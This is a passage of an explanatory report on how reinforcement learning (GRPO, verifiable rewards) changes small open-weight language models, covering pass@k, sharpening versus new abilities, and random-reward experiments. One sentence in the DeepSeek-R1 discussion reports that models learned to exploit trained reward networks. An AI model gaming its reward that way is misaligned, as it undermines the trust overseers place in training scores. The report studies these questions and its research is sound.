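# How far small open-weight language models improve themselves through reinforcement learning

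## What a reinforcement-learning loop is and who decides what in it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It generates an answer, a proof or a piece of code by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. There are usually billions of them. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Any later training is called post-training.

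Reinforcement learning is one kind of post-training. The model attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and a training program changes the weights so that the higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Then the changed model tries again. The base model in such an experiment is the model before this training starts, even if it had already had some post-training.

Researchers often describe the result as self-improvement because the model trains on its own attempts, though in most of these experiments people choose the tasks, the scoring and many settings. Any one of those choices can determine whether a run works, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from its designers without first examining each part of the loop.

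### Which models count as small and open

"Small" means roughly 0.5 to 30 billion parameters, a size that a university group can train. The largest open models are about ninety times the top of that range. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest model released each month by Chinese laboratories had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarizes these figures from a survey by Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models. But among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those above 100 billion for 1%.

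A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run it and train it further. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses the stricter term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Few developers release all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. This matters for experiments on self-improvement because, if outsiders don't know what a base model was pretrained on, they can't check whether that data included the test questions.

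The families that come up most often are Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Olmo from the nonprofit institute Ai2. The current model Qwen3.8-27B is near the upper end of the small range. Alibaba released it on August 14, 2026, and within about a month it was the most-liked model on Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face's Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). Qwen matters more here than the other families because the three most recent entries on Lambert's list of open-weight models that researchers use are all Qwen versions, so a finding about "small models" is often a finding about Qwen.

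Ai2's Olmicro models, released on November 30, 2026 with all their data and code, come in five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which puts them at the bottom of the range and partly below it. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, and the largest about a week on sixteen such machines. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the 2.7-billion-parameter base model raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), which takes the result from Ai2's announcement. There is so much of this research because gains of that size are possible on hardware available to universities.

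### One training step

The usual method for small models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks from a list, say mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The model makes several complete attempts at each task. These are the rollouts. Because the program samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, the attempts differ.
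3. A verifier scores every attempt. For mathematics it can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a key; for programming it can be a set of tests. When a program or an answer key does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.
4. The program turns each score into an advantage, a number that tells how much better or worse the attempt did than the other attempts at the same task.
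5. It changes the weights a little, so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

The next step starts with the changed model, which makes the process a loop and affects how well training works. DeepSeek's researchers compared training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on fresh attempts by the current model with training it on attempts the starting model had made in advance. The two methods worked about equally well early on, but fresh attempts later worked clearly better, presumably because the model had changed enough that the old attempts no longer resembled what it would write.

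GRPO appeals to teams with little hardware because its fourth operation needs less memory and computation. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate how good an attempt is. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, and it also has to fit in memory and be trained. GRPO drops it and uses the average score of the group of attempts as the baseline.

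### The advantage, worked through

For a group of attempts with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, two of them right (score 1) and six wrong (score 0). The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Some software computes the standard deviation with 7 in the denominator where this calculation has 8, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

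Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt reaches the right answer after a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. The score doesn't show which steps helped, so the training program relies on averages over many attempts, where useful steps appear more often in the correct ones. To keep any single update from going too far, the program caps how much change in a token's probability it counts and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

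Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every score is 0, so the mean, the standard deviation and every numerator in the formula are also 0. Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the advantages come to zero rather than an undefined 0/0. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula with this constant. If all eight succeed, the advantages are also zero. In both cases, apart from the penalty that pulls it toward the reference copy, the model learns nothing from the problem, however much computing the attempts took.

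Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how hard one problem pushes on the weights when attempts are simply right or wrong. With k right attempts out of G, the direction of the push runs from the wrong attempts toward the right ones, and the formula multiplies it by

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is the standard deviation again. Four right out of eight gives 0.5, the maximum. Two out of eight gives 0.43, and none or all eight give 0.

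If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is unanimous, meaning all succeed or all fail, is p^G + (1−p)^G. For a group of eight, that chance is less than 1% on a problem the model solves half the time and 66% on one it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups, which give no training signal, at 44% for groups of eight. Larger groups help. To get 95% of the signal that an unlimited number of attempts would give, the model needs 11 attempts at a problem it solves half the time and 69 at one it solves one time in twenty.

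A problem therefore teaches the model only while it is neither too hard to solve nor already mastered, and this range of difficulty shifts as the model improves. Someone has to keep the supply of problems within that range. In most experiments a researcher does this, either by filtering the list beforehand or by programming the loop to discard groups of attempts that give no learning signal and draw new ones. Descriptions of what the model achieved rarely mention this work.

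Choosing to divide by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, a bias that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out. On Big-Math, by Bay and Yearick's calculation, this raises these problems' share of the total push from 13.9% to 24.7%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Whether that is an improvement depends on which problems the people training the model want it to learn from.

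### Measuring the result: pass@1 and pass@k

The plainest measure of a model is its accuracy with one attempt per problem, written pass@1. A second measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula now in general use. Make n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c right ones, and compute

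$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

then average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For the problem with two right attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. It is tempting to take the success rate of 0.25 and calculate 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 0.68, but Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased.

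The two measures can differ widely. Codex, the programming model in Chen and colleagues' paper, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. It had a 0.5% chance of solving one of the paper's sample problems on each attempt, and so a 39% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts.

Pass@k shows whether a model can produce a right answer within k attempts, but someone still has to pick out the right attempt. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 and leaves pass@100 unchanged, the training has probably made the model's existing right answers more frequent without adding new ones, an effect known as sharpening. A headline accuracy figure doesn't show whether training sharpened the model or added new answers.

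### Who makes each decision

Every run of the loop involves decisions about the tasks, the attempts, the scoring, the update rule and its settings, what to keep, and when to stop. Each is either the model's choice, meaning the trained model's own output determines it, or a designer's choice, meaning people fixed it beforehand.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO to a base model much larger than the small models this report covers, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy during training on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to recheck and correct its own steps. The paper calls this "self-evolution" and describes the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation".

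The designers still made many of the decisions. They picked the problems, wrote a prompt template that asked for reasoning before the answer, and added a reward for following that format. They scored attempts with rules rather than a trained network because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks. They set 32 problems per step, 16 attempts per problem and 10,400 steps. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the paper reports that both accuracy and length then jumped. The model learned for itself how to use the extra length, but the designers' decision to allow it is hard to reconcile with "solely".

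Other experiments let the model control more of the loop. In self-reward, the training signal comes from the model's own judgements, votes or confidence, with no outside check. With self-set tasks, the model also writes the problems, often acting as both proposer and solver. With self-written training plans, it produces its own training examples, settings or even weight changes. The table shows the typical division of labor, though individual experiments vary.

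| Decision | Ordinary RLVR | Self-reward | Self-set tasks | Self-written training plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which tasks to train on | Designers | Designers | Model, in a format the designers fix | Designers set the goal; the model writes training material |
| What each attempt contains | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| How many attempts, how long, how random | Designers | Designers | Designers | Mostly designers |
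| Which attempts count as good | Program or answer key from the designers | Model, by a rule the designers fix | Usually a program, sometimes the model's votes | Designers' test of the retrained model |
| Update rule and settings | Designers | Designers | Designers | Model picks some, from options the designers offer |
| What to keep and when to stop | Designers | Designers | Designers | Mostly designers, by test score |

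The lower rows hardly change from left to right. Even where the model writes its own problems and grades its own answers, people normally choose the learning rate, watch the test scores and pick the version of the model to report. Picking the best version after looking at a benchmark is a weak form of outside supervision.

Counting cells does not measure how much each decision matters. A model might make a choice where a random one would have worked as well. To find out, an experimenter has to remove or replace one component and run the training again, which is called an ablation.

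### What people mean by self-improvement

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of this loop. It had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had trained on the answers directly. The loop stalled on problems the model never solved, for the same reason that a model learns nothing from eight failures in GRPO, so *STaR* gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model do the scoring too. Llama 2 70B graded its own answers on a five-point scale and trained on comparisons between the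 best and the worst. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 returned to outside scoring by simple rules, a recipe that was easy to copy on small models.

All of this work has been called self-improvement, or something close to it, but the model's role has varied considerably. In the weakest sense, the model only trains on its own attempts, while people supply the questions and answers, as in STaR and R1-Zero. In a stronger sense, the model must also supply part of the supervision, by grading itself or writing its own tasks. In a still stronger sense, the model decides how its training should go.

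The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement by two conditions, autonomy and continuity. Autonomy means that the process runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, though outside verifiers and even teacher models may take part. Continuity means that each round builds on the products of earlier rounds. The definition sensibly separates automated training from training that needs people throughout. But an ordinary RLVR run arguably meets both conditions, because nobody labels anything after the start and each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. The definition does not address how much people decided before the run began.

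A model that gets better at mathematics has not necessarily become better at improving itself, and only the second kind of progress could compound. A model gets better at improving itself when it becomes better at judging its answers, writing practice problems or planning its own training, so that the next round achieves more than the last.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models", by Yuan and colleagues, comes closest among the early papers to reporting accelerating improvement, since its model got better at grading answers as well as writing them, but the results do not show acceleration. Successive versions won 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first round of self-graded training added 5.4 points and the next added 5.1, even though the later round had a better grader and three-quarters more training pairs. (A percentage point does not represent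 the same improvement at every win rate, so the exact difference between these gains matters little.) Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to level off. The designers also shaped the process more than the title suggests. People wrote the grading scale, a separate fixed model wrote the new prompts in the main experiments, and comparisons of saved versions by Claude 2, another company's model, determined when training should stop.

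A direct test of whether a model has become better at improving models would compare two training runs that start from identical weights and use the same amount of computing. The original model would serve as grader, problem writer or planner in one run, and the improved model would do the same job in the other. If the run with the improved model gains more, the model has become better at improving models. A rising benchmark score alone does not show whether it has.

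## What reinforcement learning changes in a small model

When training raises a model's score, the model may have gained a new ability, or it may just be using an old one more reliably. Either could explain why Olmicro's score on MATH-500 doubled. The difference matters for self-improvement. Once a model nearly always solves the problems it could sometimes solve before, training that only makes it more reliable can add little, whereas new abilities would give the next round of training something to build on.

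### Sharpening

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, credit the formal version of sharpening, which makes existing answers more likely without adding new ones, to a 2024 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues. The simplest kind of sharpening needs no verifier. Take the probability p(y) that the model gives to each complete answer y, raise it to a power α greater than 1, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

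$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

With α = 4, three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 87%, 11% and 2%. This improves accuracy if the most likely answer is right and lowers it otherwise. Reinforcement learning with a verifier can instead make the 20% answer more likely, because the verifier adds information about which answer is right. This still counts as sharpening, since the model could already produce that answer. Self-reward has no verifier, so it relies on the model's own preferences.

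A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a right answer to nearly every problem. Anyone who says the base model already had an ability therefore has to state how many attempts it gets, which is why the dispute is about pass@k for large k.

Suppose the base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts (its pass@1). Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is then 92%. If training raises pass@1 to 30%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. If training instead lowers pass@1 to 0.1%, pass@256 drops to 23%. A model can therefore gain a lot in average accuracy and still become less likely to solve, even in many attempts, some problems that it used to solve occasionally.

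### The dispute of 2025

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, giving both as many as 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models won with one attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. They also followed one GRPO run in detail, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2,000 competition problems:

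| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. By step 450, at 128 problems per step, the run had gone through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so some of the late narrowing may come from repeated training on a small set. The narrowing is also less general than the paper's summary suggests. After training with each of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%.

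The lists of solved problems are more persuasive. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the base model had solved 19 of them.

Lucky guesses can inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. Among the AIME problems the base model rarely solved, they found a sound solution for five of the six they could judge, compared with four of six for the trained model. Programming showed the same overall pattern, and a lucky pass is nearly impossible there because the code must pass every test.

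Their claim that the base model already contains *all* the trained model's lines of reasoning has less evidence behind it. The base model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more likely answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. They also tested distillation, in which a small model trains on answers written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at both small and large k, so their test can detect new ability.

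*ProRL* (May 2025), by NVIDIA researchers, argued the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared ProRL's model with its base on puzzles that require colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. On three versions of the puzzle, the base model solved 10% to 14% of the problems with one attempt, and the trained model solved 96% to 100%. The base model reached 100% with 64 attempts per problem on one version, 512 on another and 2,048 on the hardest. Benefiting from those attempts also requires picking out the right colouring, which is easy here because a program can check the colours, but impossible in many other tasks.

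On graphs with 20 points, the trained model solved 88.1% of the puzzles with one attempt and 98.0% with two, while the base model solved none in either case. Two attempts are too few to tell whether training added a new ability, because on graphs with 15 points the base model solved only 16% of the puzzles with two attempts but all of them with 512.

Prolonged training also requires adjustments along the way. A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, describes eight successive runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about 136,000 tasks from five fields and 16,000 GPU-hours. When the researchers extended the first run, the model's programming score dropped sharply. They recovered by resetting the reference copy that limits how far the model can change, and in later runs they added data, penalized answers that never ended and doubled the number of attempts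 per problem. One-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic gain came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in a box when the puzzles required a tag.

*Scaling Up RL* didn't measure pass@k at large k, so it can't settle the dispute, but it does show how much the two sides' experiments differed. Its starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers through distillation, the only method that widened coverage in the tests by Yue and colleagues. The model then trained on dozens of times as many tasks as the 2,000 that Yue and colleagues used.

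### Changing a few tokens

Pass@k scores whole answers, so it doesn't show what the trained model does differently while writing one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied this difference by intervening on the base model as it wrote. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, after removing training problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023, and chose the version to test by its score on a separate set. On the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts each, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then measured how much of this 9.32-point gain each intervention recovered.

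They used power sampling to test whether the simplest kind of sharpening, the formula above with α = 4, would be enough. Computing the sum over all possible answers is infeasible, so the method, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, approximates the sharpening. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects each rewrite based on the probability the model assigns to the result. On MATH-500, this raised the base model's accuracy from 71.10% to 73.45%, compared with 84.37% for the trained model. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, but always taking the most probable token scored 13.33% with far less computing. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.58%, slightly below ordinary sampling. The trained model scored about 23% in both years.

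So blanket sharpening does not reproduce the gain, at least with this sampler and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The limit matters because the sampler handled long answers poorly. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and about twice as many ended in repetition. A more accurate approximation of sharpening might do better. The result also does not apply to sharpening in which a verifier picks the answers to favour.

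Using some of the trained model's tokens worked much better. At each position, Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' most probable tokens. Where these agreed, the base model sampled as usual. Where they differed, at about 4% of positions, the program inserted the trained model's token. This hybrid scored 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

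The base model generated 96% of the hybrid's tokens. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the borrowed 4% came to roughly 250 tokens per answer. Each borrowed token also became part of the text that the base model continued from. On its own, the base model produced answers averaging 3,248 tokens, about half the hybrid's length.

All 1,920 hybrid answers began with the same borrowed word, "Alright". When the researchers forced the base model to begin with that word and gave it no other help, it scored 13.23%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The hybrid's 90.5% already includes this share, because its answers also start with "Alright". Later borrowed tokens added 5.2 points on top of the opening, or 56% of the gain. Nobody tested the later tokens without the opening, so the 56% can't be treated as their separate effect. They may work only in answers that begin with "Alright".

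Part of the benefit could come from committing to one token where the base model would have sampled at random. To test this, the researchers kept the opening and inserted the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. The result was 14.74%, so most of the later benefit depends on which token the trained model ranks highest.

The gain from those preferences seems to depend on making particular choices at the right moments, and simply adding words that go with rechecking doesn't help. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times. But a rule that forced "Wait" into the base model's answers at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.48%, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening cut it to 0.26%. In successful hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary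 changes of wording.

A larger run, with at least 256 attempts per problem, tested coverage:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 43.29% | 52.50% | 61.64% |
| Trained model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 51.85% | 57.10% | 61.40% |
| Hybrid | 18.98% | 41.69% | 54.73% | 60.96% | 67.50% |

The first two rows repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, in which the trained model's lead over the base model is gone at 256 attempts. With that many attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, and the confidence interval for the difference (0.8 to 11.0 points) excludes zero. The hybrid's lead over the base model is almost as large, but its interval (−0.3 to 10.7) includes zero. Generating 92% of answers entirely with the trained model and the rest with the base model matched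 the hybrid's pass@1 but reached only 61.45% at 256 attempts, so mixing the models within each answer matters. The drawback is that the hybrid runs both models at every token.

These figures suggest that a trained model may have learned to make better choices even when pass@k results show it solving no more problems than its base model. The reduced variety of its answers may hide the improvement. Across 16 answers to a problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model used 3.2. But Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model couldn't produce, and a hybrid that draws nearly all its tokens from the base model could hardly show that.

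### Looking inside the model

Researchers also look for new abilities by searching the model's internal activity for new features. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into a few active features at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a line break. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during GRPO training, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

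About ten features changed substantially, mostly near the model's output. The features that grew respond to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, while those that shrank respond to the people, objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues graded each answer strictly, requiring the right number inside the required tag, and leniently, requiring only the right number. A short run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% but lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the improvement that the reward measured came from writing the tag. When they strengthened the features that grew during training in the base model, it reached 19.2% strict and 33.3% lenient accuracy, slightly more than the trained model, and this gain was also mainly in format. According to the abstract, this recovers around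 80% of the training gain, but that figure doesn't follow from these scores.

They then took a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and collected 29 grade-school word problems that it got wrong before training, when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after training. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. It was already right 23.5% of the time with one attempt, so these problems were not at the edge of its ability. The result is a reason not to count newly right answers as new abilities, but it is little evidence about hard problems.

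In the same paper, showing the base model a few worked examples raised its accuracy on the grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. If a few examples can raise accuracy on easy problems almost as much as training does, it is less surprising that some models improve even under random rewards.

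Longer training improved more than the format of answers. Du and colleagues found that an early plateau, which could have passed for a limit of the model, came from the training schedule. The schedule had gradually reduced the learning rate to almost nothing. They restarted from that point with a constant rate for 2,000 more steps, and lenient accuracy, which counts a correct number in any format, reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the base model. Since this measures accuracy with one attempt, the gain could still come from sharpening.

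Tic-tac-toe allows a cleaner check on format, because a program can work out the best move in every position. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on the game. Untrained models that had to use the required answer format found the best move 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, and trained ones 27% to 76%, so format explains little of the gain. The features that came to dominate inside the best model tracked how far the game had progressed, which can be read directly from the prompt. Features for strategic situations, such as a forced block, were less prominent, and the models chose matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only a little more than half the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that training reorganizes the information in the model without adding to it. Their evidence concerns what the model represents, but a model can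 also become more capable by making better use of features it already has, and the rise in best moves suggests that these models did.

### When training improves a strategy

With a pretrained model, nobody knows exactly what it could do beforehand. Krishnamurthy and colleagues got around this by inventing an arithmetic with eleven scrambled symbols for numbers and teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct how to solve problems in it. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations; others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can work forward from the start, which suits the former, or backward from the end, which suits the latter. The researchers taught separate copies one method or both, on problems of two to five steps, and then applied reinforcement learning. This is how the copies scored on problems of six to nine steps:

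| Method taught beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

At first, the copy that knew both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of training on the longer problems, it learned which method suits which kind of problem, which accounted for most of its gain. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. Training on easy problems was enough to start it, as the rise from 47.0% to 60.0% shows.

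Strategy improvement, the paper's term for carrying out a known method with fewer mistakes, took longer and appeared only with harder training problems. The backward-only copy improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to the backward method. It stayed at about 12% on problems suited to the forward method, because it never found that method by itself.

The same limit applied to chaining problems. Copies that had seen chains of two during teaching learned to solve chains of three to five, but a copy that had mastered the separate problems without ever seeing a chain made no progress. This conflicts with a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately. The reason for the difference is unclear.

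### How rare is too rare

If a model almost never uses the right method, the method may not succeed often enough during training for the model to learn it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often is enough. They trained tiny language models from scratch on a puzzle game, which let them set exactly how common each action was. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed this switch from key to hammer, then ran GRPO.

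The model can learn the switch from a GRPO group only if at least one attempt in the group makes the switch and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains such a win with probability 1 − (1−q)^N. Summing this probability over all groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before training. In 400 runs, the model had a 10% chance of learning the switch when the expected number was about 10, a 50% chance at about 35, and a 90% chance at about 80. If the action wins once in a thousand attempts and each group has eight attempts, a run needs about 4,400 groups to reach an expected 35 successful ones.

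This changes the advice on group size. Bay and Yearick calculated that larger groups give more signal per problem, but for the same total number of attempts, they also cover fewer problems. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, and one of ten did with groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times, which also meant eight times as many attempts, raised the result for groups of 256 to ten of ten.

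When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 pretraining decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer because the key kept earning rewards. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch, almost exactly the number that the count predicted. The 90 runs alone would have suggested that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing behavior. Runs that learned the switch usually learned it for all nine kinds of obstacle. In one run, the model learned to use the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle without ever trying it there during training.

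The figure of 35 applies only to this game and training setup. The models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, well below what counts as small elsewhere, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. More generally, the same method can succeed or fail at discovering a rare action depending on the budget, which the designer chooses.

### When each side is right

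The sharpening account fits short training runs on problems that the base model already solves occasionally, especially when those problems are no harder than ones it has seen before. In these cases, much of the gain may come from formatting, a better opening or a better choice among known methods, and the base model will usually solve the same problems if given a few hundred attempts.

The evidence that reinforcement learning gives a small model new abilities is stronger when the training problems are harder than earlier ones, the model already has the methods they require, and the run is long enough for rare successes to accumulate. These experiments show models extending a method to longer problems and applying it where they had never tried it, but none shows a small model inventing a method from scratch.

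Part of the disagreement comes from treating reliability and ability as separate. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, and training raises this to 99.5%. On five-step problems, its accuracy rises from 59% to 98%. The base model would solve practically all of these problems within 256 attempts, so training appears only to make solutions it could already find more likely. On 100-step problems, the base model has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts, while the trained model has a 61% chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

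## Gains that appear without informative rewards

Suppose a small model scores 50% on a mathematics test, trains on its own attempts for a day, and then scores 70%. The model may have learned from the verifier's rewards for right attempts, but training also changes how it sets out its answers, how much it writes and which of its habits it uses most, all of which affect the score. Researchers can separate these effects by training with a reward that doesn't depend on whether an attempt is right, much as medical trials use a placebo to separate a drug's effect from everything else that happens to a patient.

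### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used rewards of this kind to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics. Each run used GRPO for 300 steps, and only the rule for rewarding an attempt differed between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
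| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Giving each attempt a 50% chance of being rewarded, regardless of its answer, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct scoring. Chances of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% eventually worked about as well, but rewarding no attempts had no effect.

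Rewarding wrong answers can still reinforce useful behavior. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the attempts that reached them contained mostly sound reasoning. An attempt also had to state its answer in a readable form to earn the reward. Rewards assigned by coin toss are a better control because they don't depend on the answer.

On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewards for correct answers clearly did better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In other model families, Llama and Olmo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong-answer rewards, and the Olmo 2 models improved substantially only with rewards for correct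 answers.

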